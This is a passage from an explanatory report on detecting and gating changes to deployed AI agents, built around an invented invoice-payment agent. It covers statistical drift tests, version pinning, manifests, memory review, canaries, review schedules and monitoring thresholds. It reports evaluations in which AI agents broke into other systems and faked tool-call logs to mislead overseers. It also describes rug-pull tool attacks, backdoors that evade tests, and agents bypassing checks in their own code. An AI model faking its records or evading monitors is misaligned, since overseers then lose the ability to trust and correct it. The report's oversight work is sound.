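4. The program multiplies the bettor's wealth by [1 + φ(*b* old) − φ(*b* new)] / e^ε, where ε is the amount of change that the operator is willing to tolerate.
5. If the wealth reaches 20, the program raises an alarm.

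If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. A larger tolerance ε reduces the wealth slightly in every round, so the wealth can grow on average only if the shift exceeds ε.

For the invoice agent, a simple version could replace the neural network with fixed stakes of 0.2 for a correct decision and −0.2 for a wrong one, with no tolerance. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when the old version is right and the new one is wrong, by 0.6 in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. Nine invoices of the first kind and none of the second would raise it to about 20.7 and trigger the alarm. If the error rate rises from 2% to 5% and the two versions' errors are unrelated, the alarm takes about 440 invoices on average, though sometimes many more. The company can check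 after every invoice without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

Richter and colleagues tested their method on three open models whose safety training they had deliberately weakened. Using up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of the least altered versions, with a false alarm rate below 5%. In a test of translation quality, it nearly always told two models apart after only 100 prompts.

They also propose choosing the tolerance by measuring how much the scores shift when only something harmless changes, such as the sampling settings or the prompt's wording. An operator could do the same by running its agent with two equally good versions of its instructions. It should also save plenty of scores from the old version of the agent, because it may not be able to run that version after the supplier replaces the model.

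### What the tests miss

Tests that read only the first token are hard to apply to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services hide that reasoning. For this reason, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues could not apply B3IT to two OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Stability Monitor avoids the problem by discarding any reasoning and using the first token of the visible answer, but the tester still pays for the reasoning on each request.

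An agent with a separate memory for each user has no single configuration to test. If the invoice agent kept separate notes for each of 12 clerks, fully testing every version would take about 7,000 runs. Testing it with an empty memory would show whether the model, instructions and tools still work together. It would not reveal an instruction in one clerk's notes to skip delivery records, which the company would do better to look for by reading the notes.

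The test can also miss rare failures. If the agent makes no serious mistake in 590 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or one invoice in 200. A failure that occurs once in 5,000 invoices has only an 11% chance of appearing in the test. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to find very isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular trigger. Running more ordinary invoices will hardly help find these, so the company has to write test cases for the failures it fears most, such as an email asking to change a vendor's bank details.

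Finally, an agent can reach the same result in a different way. Suppose a new model stops looking up the delivery record and pays whatever matches the order. It will be right whenever the goods arrived in full, so the error rate on the held-back invoices may barely move. An operator would see the difference much sooner in the log of tool calls, which Stella Laurenzo used in her audit of Claude Code. If the share of invoices for which the agent checks the delivery record drops from 98% to 60%, about 20 runs of each version are enough to detect it.

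## Which changes can be made to wait for approval, and at what cost?

Most tests detect a change only after the agent has started using it, and by then the invoice agent may have paid the wrong amount. The operator can keep some changes out of live use until somebody has tested and approved them, but only if the operator controls when they take effect. The invented company decides when to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, but Anthropic decides when to change its own servers.

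### Pinning the model version

An operator pins a model by naming one fixed version in every request. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID stay the same for the ID's lifetime, and that any update gets a new ID. A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed version. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs starting with the 4.6 generation.

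Pinning a model ID takes almost no effort, but it does not prevent changes to the software around the model. Anthropic says the parts that can change include the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic, which selects each next word. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an update to this software the most likely cause. The three faults of August and September 2025 all arose there, so pinning would not have prevented them.

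When the supplier retires a pinned model, the operator faces all the postponed changes at once. A company that pinned GPT-5 in August 2025 has until 11 December 2026 to move, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. To plan ahead, operators can have a program look up a model's shutdown date through OpenAI's API, or export a list from Anthropic of which of their access keys still use which model. OpenAI advises running representative requests on both models before switching, and may let some customers keep a retired model on dedicated capacity.

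### Version control for instructions and tools

Version control is software that keeps every version of a file, along with its author and date. An organisation can set it to require a second person's approval before a new version takes effect. If the harness loads the agent's instructions only from version control, the clerk's line "Treat carriage as freight" cannot reach the agent until somebody else has approved it. OpenAI is in effect pushing customers towards this arrangement by telling those who stored prompts on its servers to move them into their own code.

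*Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) proposes a registry of an organisation's agents, prompts and tools with their versions, along with a "golden" set of critical cases that a changed agent must handle correctly before release. Similarly, Anthropic now runs broad evaluations on each change to Claude Code's system prompt. The paper also warns that teams keep adding local instructions, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. It recommends moving some rules out of the prompt and into software that checks them.

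A company cannot put another firm's files under its own version control, but for each tool on that firm's server it can keep an approved copy of the name, description and input format, and have the harness refuse the tool if any of these change. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) mentions the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after somebody has vetted it but is still trusted. The check stops a rug pull that rewrites the description, but not one that changes only the code behind it. It also blocks harmless rewordings, so the invoice agent might stand idle all night because somebody at the other firm corrected a typo.

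### A manifest for each action

An approval covers a particular version of the agent, so the company has to know which version made each payment. It can identify versions with a manifest, a list that identifies every part of the configuration. For files, a manifest usually contains a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. The invoice agent's manifest would hold the model ID, the Claude Agent SDK version, the agent's permissions, and hashes of its instructions, tool definitions, policy folder and notes. If every payment record included the manifest's own hash, the accountant could list all payments made under a configuration nobody had approved.

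The payment system could go further and use the record to block payments from an unapproved configuration. That check would have to exclude the agent's notes, or the first note the agent stored each morning would stop all payments.

Gertler and colleagues propose recording what ships at release, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any material changes during it, and the state at the end. For each change, the record includes who or what requested it, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. Their example, Claude Code, does not automatically produce the start, change and end records for individual runs, although its logs allow a partial reconstruction. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a finer record that ties each action to hashes of the agent's software, tools and skills, and to the person who approved it. It also keeps the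 approval prompt that person saw, which would help in judging whether the approval was meaningful.

Logging agents' actions takes little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. A million actions would take up about half a gigabyte.

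Making the record trustworthy is harder. An agent that can switch off an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the record, so Gertler and colleagues want the record kept where the agent cannot write to it. Even then, false entries can get in. During the July 2026 evaluations in which OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, the agents shared ways to fake tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one executed. Investigators found small fakes of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The company using the invoice agent should therefore compare the agent's log with the payment system's list of payments and the mail system's list of emails.

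### Holding memory writes for review

Most memory systems decide what to store by a fixed extraction rule, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, so nobody approves a note before it takes effect. *memorywire* (2026) describes a format that adds this step:

1. The agent proposes to store, merge or delete a note.
2. The software works out how the proposal differs from what is already in memory.
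3. A person sees the difference and approves or rejects it.
4. The software changes the memory only after approval.

On 12 May the reviewer would see the proposed note "Halden Paper: pay without delivery record". It looks like an ordinary rule, so a reviewer who had not heard about the broken scanner might well approve it. The reviewer would also need to see the clerk's original sentence, which included the word "today". *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers systems that attach the source, version and time to each note when the agent writes it, which would make the clerk's sentence easy to find.

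Approval takes a person's time. If the agent proposes 40 notes a day and each takes two minutes to check against its source, the review takes 80 minutes a day. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) replaces the reviewer with a model. The software asks the model several times whether a proposed fact has support, and stores the fact only if the average support is high enough. This should help against facts that the model invented, but the Halden note would quite possibly pass, because the clerk did say almost exactly that.

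*MemLineage* (2026) lets the agent store notes freely and checks them later, when the agent attempts a sensitive action. The software signs each note, labels how far to trust it and records which earlier notes it came from, so that a gate can examine the notes behind the action. In the paper's simulated attacks, this protected the agent as well as blunter methods that restrict its memory, and lost fewer useful memories. For the invoice agent, a person would review only the notes a payment depends on, instead of all 40 a day.

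### Keeping the mandate out of the agent's reach

The agent's mandate is what the company authorises it to do. If the mandate exists only in a prompt or a file that the agent can edit, any change to the agent may also change the mandate. A simple first step is to make the instruction and skill files read-only for the agent's account, so that the agent can propose a new version of a skill but cannot put it into use.

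*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that access rights can block an action outright, which instructions cannot, but apply regardless of what the agent did before. It also warns that an agent that can write code might bypass checks inside its own code. It proposes a separate policy engine that examines each proposed action together with the steps that led to it. For example, if the invoice agent had the right to correct vendors' details and the right to pay, each fairly harmless alone, a policy engine could refuse any payment to a bank account that the agent itself had entered that week. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

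Hydari and colleagues sort actions by how much harm they could do, and two of their categories closely fit the invoice agent. The agent may schedule payments on its own within registered limits on amount and vendor, but can only propose payments outside them. Changes to master data, the central records that would include the vendor file, need a person's authorisation by default. If warning signs such as errors or overrides pass a threshold, the system reduces the agent's authority until someone retests it.

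Limits of this kind are the most dependable of the available means, though they restrict only what the software can check.

### Limited release and rollback

A new version can first handle a small share of the work while the old one handles the rest, an arrangement engineers call a canary. Lonkar recommends setting in advance how many requests it receives, which tools it may use and for how long. Somebody must have the authority to stop it, and the new version must not change itself during the trial. For agents that alter records or trigger outside processes, he suggests a shadow mode may suit better. In shadow mode, the invoice agent's new version would decide the same invoices as the old one but pay none of them.

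A canary is better at limiting damage than at finding errors. If the company handles 1,000 invoices a month and gives the new version 5% of them for two weeks, the new version will process about 25. Even if it gets 5% of invoices wrong, there is a 28% chance that all 25 will be right.

When a new version performs badly, the company can roll back to the previous configuration. To do so, it needs the old instructions, tool versions and settings, a model that the supplier still offers, and a copy of the agent's memory from before the change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes pairing an editable memory with a log that nobody can alter, so that an operator can reconstruct the agent's notes. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory also removes every useful note added since then, unless somebody sorts the notes by hand.

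Rollback cannot undo a payment. If the agent has paid Halden Paper $3,850 instead of $3,500, the company has to ask for the $350 back or deduct it from the next invoice. Neither will work if the money went to a fraudster who had changed the vendor's bank details. Lonkar advises operators to identify irreversible actions before a new version goes live and to control them more strictly. Holding the new version's payments for two days before the money leaves would make many of them reversible, but some vendors would be paid later.

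### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution, published in November 2026, combines several of these means into one procedure for changes that an agent proposes to itself. Take the skill that the invoice agent rewrote so that it would query only freight charges above $400. The rewritten version is the candidate, and it would have to pass these steps:

1. The operator freezes the candidate, so that neither the agent nor anyone else can adjust it in the light of the results.
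2. The old and new versions handle the same fresh invoices, none of which played any part in producing the change.
3. The candidate has to show a real gain on at least one goal chosen beforehand, such as fewer needless queries. The gain must exceed a set minimum even after an allowance for chance.
4. It may lose no more than a set amount on each protected ability, such as catching charges that the company does not owe.
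5. It has to pass every mandatory check, for instance that it has gained no new permissions. No score, however high, outweighs a failed check.
6. It goes into a limited release, and the operator adopts it permanently only if that goes well.

If the evidence is inconclusive, the old version stays. The operator measures the gain in step 3 against the current version, but tests the protected abilities against a fixed reference version. Otherwise five updates in a row could each lose two percentage points against the one before, and the agent would be ten points worse without failing a test. To adopt a newer reference, the operator has to test it against the previous one, and any loss it accepts there counts towards the total.

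#### What the evidence costs

Score each decision 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the old version's score from the new version's on the same invoice. Each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent differences can stray above the true average:

P(observed average − true average ≥ *u*) ≤ e^(−*nu*²/2)

To have at most a 5% chance of overstating the new version by 0.05 or more, the company sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and *u* to 0.05, and solves for *n*:

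*n* = 2 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 2,400

The company therefore needs about 2,400 fresh pairs for each protected ability, or ten weeks of invoices at 1,000 a month. With that many pairs, a candidate passes if it does at least as well as the reference in the sample. A candidate exactly as good as the reference would still fail nearly half the time by chance. To accept such a candidate at least 95% of the time, the company needs four times as many pairs, about 9,600.

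A margin of 0.05 is also loose for this agent, since it would let an error rate of 2% rise to 7%. A margin of 0.01 takes about 60,000 pairs. Some abilities are used too rarely to test this way. The freight queries caught one charge a month that the company did not owe, so collecting 2,400 real cases would take 200 years. The company would have to invent such invoices, and the guarantee would then apply only to those.

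The test needs so many pairs partly because Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the differences except their range. Both versions of the invoice agent are right on most invoices, so most differences are zero. Lonkar mentions a tighter bound that uses the observed spread of the differences. If each version made independent errors on 2% of invoices, that bound would require roughly 600 pairs instead of 2,400.

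Lonkar's full procedure needs many more observations because it divides the 5% among all the tests and all future candidates, and because it checks the grader. A language model that grades the decisions may overrate a candidate because of its style, so the procedure uses a second sample to compare the model's grades with those of a more trusted procedure, such as an accountant's judgement. In his planning example, with three tests and a gap of 0.10 between the candidate's true result and the pass mark, the first candidate needs 84,564 observations per test and the tenth needs 158,247.

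Lonkar, the paper's author, has tested the procedure only in simulation, not on a real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns offered ten updates, about half of them harmful. When the grader overrated the updates by 0.25, a gate that took its scores as correct let through at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, while Lonkar's gate let through none. But with samples of 5,000, his gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates. When he checked the grader on unrepresentative cases, harmful updates got through in every campaign.

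Few operators would have the resources for the full statistics. A small company could still freeze the candidate, test it on fresh cases and refuse to let a high score make up for a failed mandatory check. These steps take far fewer resources, but they don't provide the guarantee.

### The case against gating everything

Requiring approval for changes delays repairs as well as harmful changes. If the invented company had pinned its version of the Claude Agent SDK before 26 March, it would probably have avoided the bug that discarded the model's reasoning. Pinning it a week later would have kept the bug in place, and Anthropic's 10 April repair would have had to wait for the change board's next fortnightly meeting while the agent went on overpaying.

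Approval gates can also remove the benefit of an agent that learns. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) argues that versioning a prompt records only where an agent started, because its later behaviour depends on what it has experienced since. Its invented example is a customer-support agent that starts offering refunds outside the approved guidelines, and customers like this. The paper proposes storing regular snapshots of what the agent has learned, trying out new tools in a test environment, and letting a supervisor widen the agent's authority as it proves reliable. It is a position paper with no measurements. Its proposals also include many approvals, so it argues against a single gate at release more than against gates in general.

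The worst effect of making changes wait for approval may be that people approve them without scrutiny, which leaves a record that looks like control. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can properly review, and that a reviewer under time pressure may just approve a long request. In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), one engineer used programming agents to build a large system in 12 weeks, producing 18,662 recorded changes to the software, or about 220 a day. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken more than seven hours a day. A violation can also happen before the request for approval arrives.

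The engineer instead turned recurring failures into automated checks that constrained the agents' later work. He co-wrote the paper, and a single case without a comparison cannot show that this works better. But the arithmetic applies to any operator whose agents change often. Such an operator has to reserve human review for changes that could do irreversible harm, and leave the rest to automatic tests or to advance approval of a whole type of change. Some regulators similarly approve a manufacturer's plan of changes before the manufacturer makes them.

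### What waits in the invoice agent, and what does not

| Change | How the company can hold it back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Pinned ID, and a test on past invoices before switching | Hundreds of test runs, and a deadline when the old model retires |
| New version of the SDK | Fixed version number | Repairs arrive late |
| Edited instructions or purchasing policy | Version control with a second reader | A wait for each edit |
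| Reworded tool definition | Comparison with an approved copy | The agent may stop over a harmless edit |
| Wider permissions | Sign-off by the agent's owner | Slower fixes to vendor records |
| New lasting note | Review before storage, or before a payment relies on it | A person's time, or some stopped payments |
| Skill that the agent rewrote | Read-only files, and a test before adoption | Fewer improvements, and invented cases for rare errors |

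The purchasing policy is the easiest of these to overlook. The harness should read only an approved copy of the folder, and whoever approves a new version of the policy has to remove or date the old one in the same step.

Several changes still happen without approval. Anthropic can alter its servers, and the firm behind the vendor look-up can alter its code, without the company having any say. Within a session, a clerk's instruction takes effect immediately, as does a summary that replaces the history. Having a person approve each summary would mean stopping the agent until he had read it. Vendors will also keep changing their invoices.

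The payment system's limits still apply to all of these changes, but the $5,000 rule restricts only single payments. If one ungated change made the agent pay 50 wrong invoices of $4,900 in a night, the company would lose $245,000 without any payment breaking the rule. A $40,000 cap on the agent's daily total would stop it after the eighth payment.

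## When should an agent's controls be reviewed?

A daily cap limits what an unapproved change can cost, but the company still has to check whether the agent matches invoices correctly. A control review is a fresh check that a control works on the current system. The accountant's April sample was such a review, and its result is good evidence only until something changes that affects the matching.

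The Gulf News opinion article *As AI agents evolve, outdated risk assessments could give corporate boards false assurance* describes an agent that recommends purchasing exceptions for a person to approve. The company's controls for that role pass testing. Later, somebody connects a new data source or lets the agent approve some exceptions itself, but the old test result stays on file. The article argues that such a pass can be more dangerous than a failure, because a failure draws attention while a pass "invites everyone to move on".

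Suppose the invoice agent makes 800 payments a month and a new model raises its error rate from 2% to 5%. If a test fails the next day, the company stops the payments and looks for the cause. If the last test passed and the next is three months away, the agent makes about 72 extra wrong payments in the meantime, and anyone who asks is told that the controls work. An out-of-date failure does less harm, because if the company has already fixed the fault, someone only loses a day checking an agent that works correctly.

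An operator can start a review because one is scheduled, because it knows something has changed, or because monitoring has raised an alarm.

### Reviews on a calendar

A calendar review takes place even if nobody has noticed a change, but a change can go unreviewed until the next scheduled date. A formula from database research can estimate this delay. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina studied how long a stored copy of a web page stays up to date when a program fetches the page again at fixed intervals. Like that copy, a control result goes out of date at the first material change, meaning one that could alter the result, and stays out of date until the next review.

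Assume that material changes arrive at random, *r* of them a month on average, and that reviews come every *T* months:

1. The chance that nothing has changed *t* months after a review is e^(−*rt*).
2. Averaged over the whole interval, the result is current for a share (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*) of the time.
3. For the rest of the time, it describes a superseded configuration:

stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

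With one material change a month, and ten hours of the accountant's time for each review, the company would face these choices:

| Reviews | *rT* | Stale share | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 3 | 68% | 40 |
| Monthly | 1 | 37% | 120 |
| Four a month | 0.25 | 12% | 480 |

Moving from quarterly to monthly reviews takes 80 more hours a year and lowers the stale share by 31 percentage points. The next step up in frequency takes another 360 hours a year and lowers it by a further 25 points.

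The rate of one change a month is an assumption. The two studies that monitored model services found about 0.9 and 2.4 suspected or lasting changes per endpoint per year, but they covered only the model, not instructions, documents or memory. At 2.4 changes a year, the results of quarterly reviews would be out of date 25% of the time.

The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently. Cho and Garcia-Molina report that this assumption fits real web pages well, after following 270 sites for more than four months. But an agent's changes often come together, as when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and a new line in the system prompt on the same day. If changes always came in pairs, the quarterly figure would fall from 68% to 48%.

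A company with many agents might pick one at random for each review, so that nobody can prepare for it. The stale share is then 1 − 1/(1 + *rT*), or 75% if each agent averages four reviews a year. This is higher than under the fixed schedule because some agents wait much longer than others for a review.

Cho and Garcia-Molina point out that reviewing the fastest-changing agents most often can be the wrong choice. Suppose one agent changes once a year, another changes nine times, and the company can do ten reviews a year. If it divides them one to nine, each agent's review results are current 63% of the time. If it gives each agent five, the results are current 91% and 46% of the time, an average of about 69%. The second agent changes so often that extra reviews of it achieve little. This calculation treats the two agents as equally important, so it would not apply if the fast-changing one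 made all the payments.

A test on a fixed day can miss a temporary change, such as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, which lasted four days.

### Reviews after a known change

A review after a known change comes just when the old result stops applying, and it can focus on what the change affects. AWS proposes sorting changes by scope and impact for approvals, and the same sorting determines how thoroughly to test them. Some laws require a new assessment after certain changes, regardless of the operator's schedule.

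Reviews triggered by a change cover only changes that somebody reports or a program detects. Slow drift produces no change request, so AWS also recommends checking periodically, for example every quarter, whether an agent still fits the business process it serves.

The PCAOB's audit standard addresses a similar gap. An auditor may rely on another auditor's report about the controls at an outside service company, but that report covers a fixed period. If significant time has passed since that period ended, the auditor must ask management what has changed at the service company. Signs of change include notices from the company, new contacts there, changes in the reports or data it delivers, new contract terms and errors in its processing. The invented company could check its model supplier for the same signs every month. It would have found Anthropic's published account of the Claude Code faults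 this way, but only after the faults had ended.

Narayanan and Nagaraj want programs to detect changes instead of relying on people to report them. At run time, one program compares a hash of the agent's system prompt with the registered hash and suspends the agent if they differ. Another queries the supplier's API for the model version in use. For the riskiest agents, the prompt check happens on every run and the version check every hour. If the model version changes, the agent is suspended until it passes new tests, and nobody may waive this requirement for agents in the top two of three risk tiers. These checks would miss a supplier's decision to send requests to different servers, because that changes neither the prompt nor the version number.

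The operator also has to know which agents it has. Optro's *Shadow AI Is Winning* (2026) found that only 34% of surveyed organisations kept a formal inventory of AI models. Optro, formerly called AuditBoard, commissioned the survey and sells governance software, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. The Gulf News article cites the same figure from research "we commissioned" and recommends using agents for control work.

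According to Mid-East.Info's *75% of Firms to Boost GRC Investments*, the survey's 822 respondents came from an online panel, worked at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and made or influenced purchasing decisions in audit, compliance or IT. The result therefore does not cover small firms. An inventory of models may leave out the agents that staff build on them, so the share of firms that could list their agents may well be lower than 34%. In Optro's breakdown, more organisations had usage policies (50%) and staff training (48%) than an inventory, which suggests that many wrote rules for AI before listing what the rules applied to.

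Reviewing every change can become expensive. Hydari and colleagues count rechecks after changes as part of a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of keeping an agent's behaviour acceptable, and suggest dividing that cost by the number of completed transactions. If the accountant's time costs $40 an hour, one ten-hour review a month costs $400, or 50 cents for each of the agent's 800 payments. A clerk at the same hourly cost who takes six minutes to handle an invoice by hand costs $4 per invoice. Eight full reviews a month would also cost $4 per payment, using up everything the agent saves. The company can't afford a full review for every edited sentence and stored note, so it needs to know in advance which controls a change could affect.

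### Reviews after an alarm

Monitoring can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what has changed. It can reveal a fault on the supplier's servers or a change in the invoices, either of which the other two triggers may miss for weeks. But the alarm comes late, because the betting test takes about 440 invoices on average to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 5%. Over those invoices, the agent makes about 13 extra wrong decisions.

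An alarm can also miss a change that does not affect the measured quantity. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a credit agent that keeps approving 73% of applications, so its output statistics do not change, but begins to approve them for different reasons, which somebody could exploit.

The main drawback is the time people spend on false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj reduce it by separating the decision to look at an agent from the decision to stop it. Their monitor measures how far the agent's recent written reasoning has moved from a reference set. If the distance passes a threshold, the monitor flags the agent, and a person reads a sample of the reasoning while the agent continues to work. The agent stops if the distance exceeds one and a half times the threshold, or if the flag stays open longer than a set limit, which is two days for the riskiest agents and 14 for the least risky.

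The company gets more from its reviews by combining calendar reviews with reviews triggered by known changes. Suppose it learns at once of nine of the year's 12 material changes and immediately reviews the controls they affect. If it also runs monthly calendar reviews, the three unnoticed changes leave the result out of date about 12% of the time. Calendar reviews alone would achieve the same share at four a month, but that takes 48 reviews a year instead of 21, and nine of the 21 cover only some of the controls.

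### What each control depends on

To review only the affected controls, the company has to write down what each control depends on before anything changes.

| Control | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The payment system refuses $5,000 or more | Each purchase arrives as one invoice; the agent has no other way to pay; the bank account in the vendor file belongs to the vendor |
| A person decides on every invoice of $5,000 or more | The agent passes these invoices on with the right amount; the person has time to read them |
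| The agent matches invoice, order and delivery record | The model consults all of them; the instructions and the policy folder hold only current rules; vendors and buyers count in the same units |
| The accountant checks 60 payments a month | Errors are common enough to appear among 60 payments, and show up against the order or the delivery record |

These dependencies also show which old test results the company can keep using. In benchmarking, an auditor relies on an earlier test of an automated control instead of repeating it. The PCAOB considers a control better suited to this if it corresponds to a defined program, the application changes little, and a reliable report shows when engineers last compiled the programs in use. The payment limit meets these conditions because it is a few lines in one program whose history IT can produce. The matching doesn't, because it depends on the model,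 the instructions, the policy folder and the notes. A manifest would show changes to the files, but no report available to the company dates every change on the model's servers. The accountant can therefore test the payment limit rarely and spend most of her time on the matching.

With the dependencies written down, the company can decide in advance what to do when something changes:

| Change | What it may break | What to retest | Who may freeze the agent | What people do until the test is over |
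|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent may skip delivery records or fail to pass on large invoices | Matching, on the held-back invoices; several invoices of $5,000 or more | The accountant or the finance manager | Decide all payments, about 40 a working day |
| New document, such as a revised purchasing policy | Old and new rules may both be in the folder | Invoices in the range where the rule has changed | Whoever signed the policy | Decide invoices between $2,500 and $5,000, about ten a day |
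| New permission to edit the vendor file | The agent can change where a payment goes | A fake request to change a vendor's bank details | IT staff on duty | Correct the vendor file; confirm changed accounts by telephone |
| New note: "pay Halden Paper without the delivery record" | Matching no longer covers that vendor | Halden invoices with missing goods | Any clerk who sees the note | Decide Halden's invoices |

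None of these changes requires the accountant to retest whether the payment system still refuses $5,000.

In the table, several people can freeze the agent because an unnecessary freeze means a few hours of manual work, while a late one may lose payments that the company cannot recover. Fewer people should be able to restart it. In the invented company, only the finance manager, who owns the agent, can do so, after reading the test results. According to Mid-East.Info, Optro's survey found that in real organisations the authority to shut down an AI system was spread over leadership, risk, IT, compliance and security, and that many had no clearly defined "kill switch". Sharing the authority is useful if each person knows they may act alone, because otherwise each department may expect another to act.

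A freeze also needn't stop all of the agent's work. After a change of model, the invoice agent could still look up the order and the delivery record and propose a payment for a clerk to make. Hydari and colleagues recommend this kind of reduced authority. If a clerk handles 40 payments a day by hand, at six minutes each, the work takes four hours. If she only confirms the agent's proposals, at two minutes each, it takes 80 minutes, but she is then relying on the matching that the company is retesting. With a new model, she should therefore open the delivery record herself. The company also has to keep a clerk who can still do the matching and has access to the payment system, or vendors will go unpaid during a freeze.

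### Agents that depend on other agents

Suppose a second agent reads emailed invoices and enters the amounts that the invoice agent pays, and a third agent forecasts the company's cash from those payments. If the reading agent fails its review, the invoice agent may match and pay wrong amounts even though it passed its own review, and the forecast will then be wrong too.

Narayanan and Nagaraj address this problem in *Recursive Governance*, their July 2026 proposal for banks. US regulators offer banks little guidance here. The OCC, the federal office that supervises national banks, left generative and agentic AI out of its revised guidance on model risk because it considers them "novel and rapidly evolving". The proposal turns the inventory from a list into a program that decides which agents may run:

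1. The program scans each agent's configuration files and records its model, its tools, a hash of its instructions and the other agents whose results it uses.
2. A formula scores the agent's risk and places it in one of three tiers.
3. The agent has to pass the tests for its tier before it may go into use.
4. Monitoring updates the agent's status, and an agent without a valid status cannot run.

The risk score is

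*R* = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools score is a sum of weights, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, and is capped at 20 so that an agent with many harmless tools doesn't reach a high tier. The invoice agent would get 4 for autonomy, because people see its exceptions but not its routine payments, and about 9 for its four tools. An impact of 5 then gives a score of 15.6, and an impact of 10 gives 27.6. Both fall in the middle tier, which runs from 15.2 to 28.5 and calls for daily checks of the prompt and the model version. So an agent with the same tools and freedom to pay invoices of $5 million would be checked no more closely, which is a weakness in the weights. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose some of the weights for their simulation and expect a bank to adjust them.

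The inventory also works as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its results. If an agent fails its tests, the program blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. Narayanan and Nagaraj tried this on 17 invented agents, forcing one that manages trades to fail. The rule blocked six agents and left ten running. One of the six, which sends alerts when the bank exceeds a limit, also used results from a healthy agent. Another, three steps away from the failure, only formatted reports. The count of six depends on how the researchers drew the arrows, so it isn't evidence of how far a failure would spread in a real bank. The rule is also strict, since it blocks an agent that uses even one unimportant figure from the failed one.

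Their simulation also revealed how a badly set alarm can disrupt such a system. The monitor converts each piece of written reasoning into a vector and compares two averages, one from 500 test runs and one from the latest 100 live runs. To set the threshold, many designers would split the 500 test runs into halves and measure how far the two averages differ by chance. That comparison underestimates the chance variation in live use, which depends on the size of both samples:

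two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

live use: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

A healthy agent's distance from its reference is therefore about 1.5 times as large in live use as the designer expects. The vectors in the simulation had 128 numbers, and with that many, the chance distance varies by only about an eighth around its average. A threshold that 5% of healthy results should exceed is then roughly 20% above the average for the two halves, which is well below the average in live use. In the simulation, a healthy top-tier agent exceeded this threshold about 90% of the time. When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead set the threshold by comparing samples of 500 and 100, all ten healthy agents stayed below it, and the monitor flagged all seven agents to which they had added drift.

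The tests used random vectors in place of the agents' reasoning, with no language model involved. The added drift was also large, so the clean separation shows that the method can work under favourable conditions. Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and that successive live runs may resemble one another, which could again make the threshold too low.

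False alarms do much more harm when the inventory can stop agents automatically. A flag on a top-tier agent that stays open for more than two days puts the agent in quarantine, which blocks everything downstream. In the simulated bank, uncleared false flags on the four top-tier agents would stop 16 of the 17 agents, although none of them had a fault. Before letting alarms freeze agents, an operator should run the monitor for several weeks and have somebody check how many of its alarms point to a real fault.

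## When do laws and standards treat a change as needing new approval?

The company chose its own rules for retesting and freezing the invoice agent. Some laws and standards also specify changes that require an organisation to reassess a system. They differ in what they count as a change, who decides whether one has happened, and what they require if nobody made the change.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

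The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says on its help pages that the Act's rules for AI systems apply to them. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Some of these are safety-related parts of regulated products such as medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, for example in recruitment, education or law enforcement. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider (usually the organisation that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

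Later changes may require a second assessment. In *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, the definition of a substantial modification covers changes made after the system has gone on sale or into service, and has two parts:

substantial modification = (not foreseen or planned in the first assessment) **and** (compliance affected **or** intended purpose changed)

*Article 43*, in the same European Commission edition, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if only its current user will keep using it.

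The invoice agent is not high-risk as it stands. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists common kinds of agent and the laws that apply to each. An agent that checks invoices against orders and triggers payments comes under EU data protection law because it handles data about employees and vendors. It becomes high-risk only if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, a use listed in Annex III.

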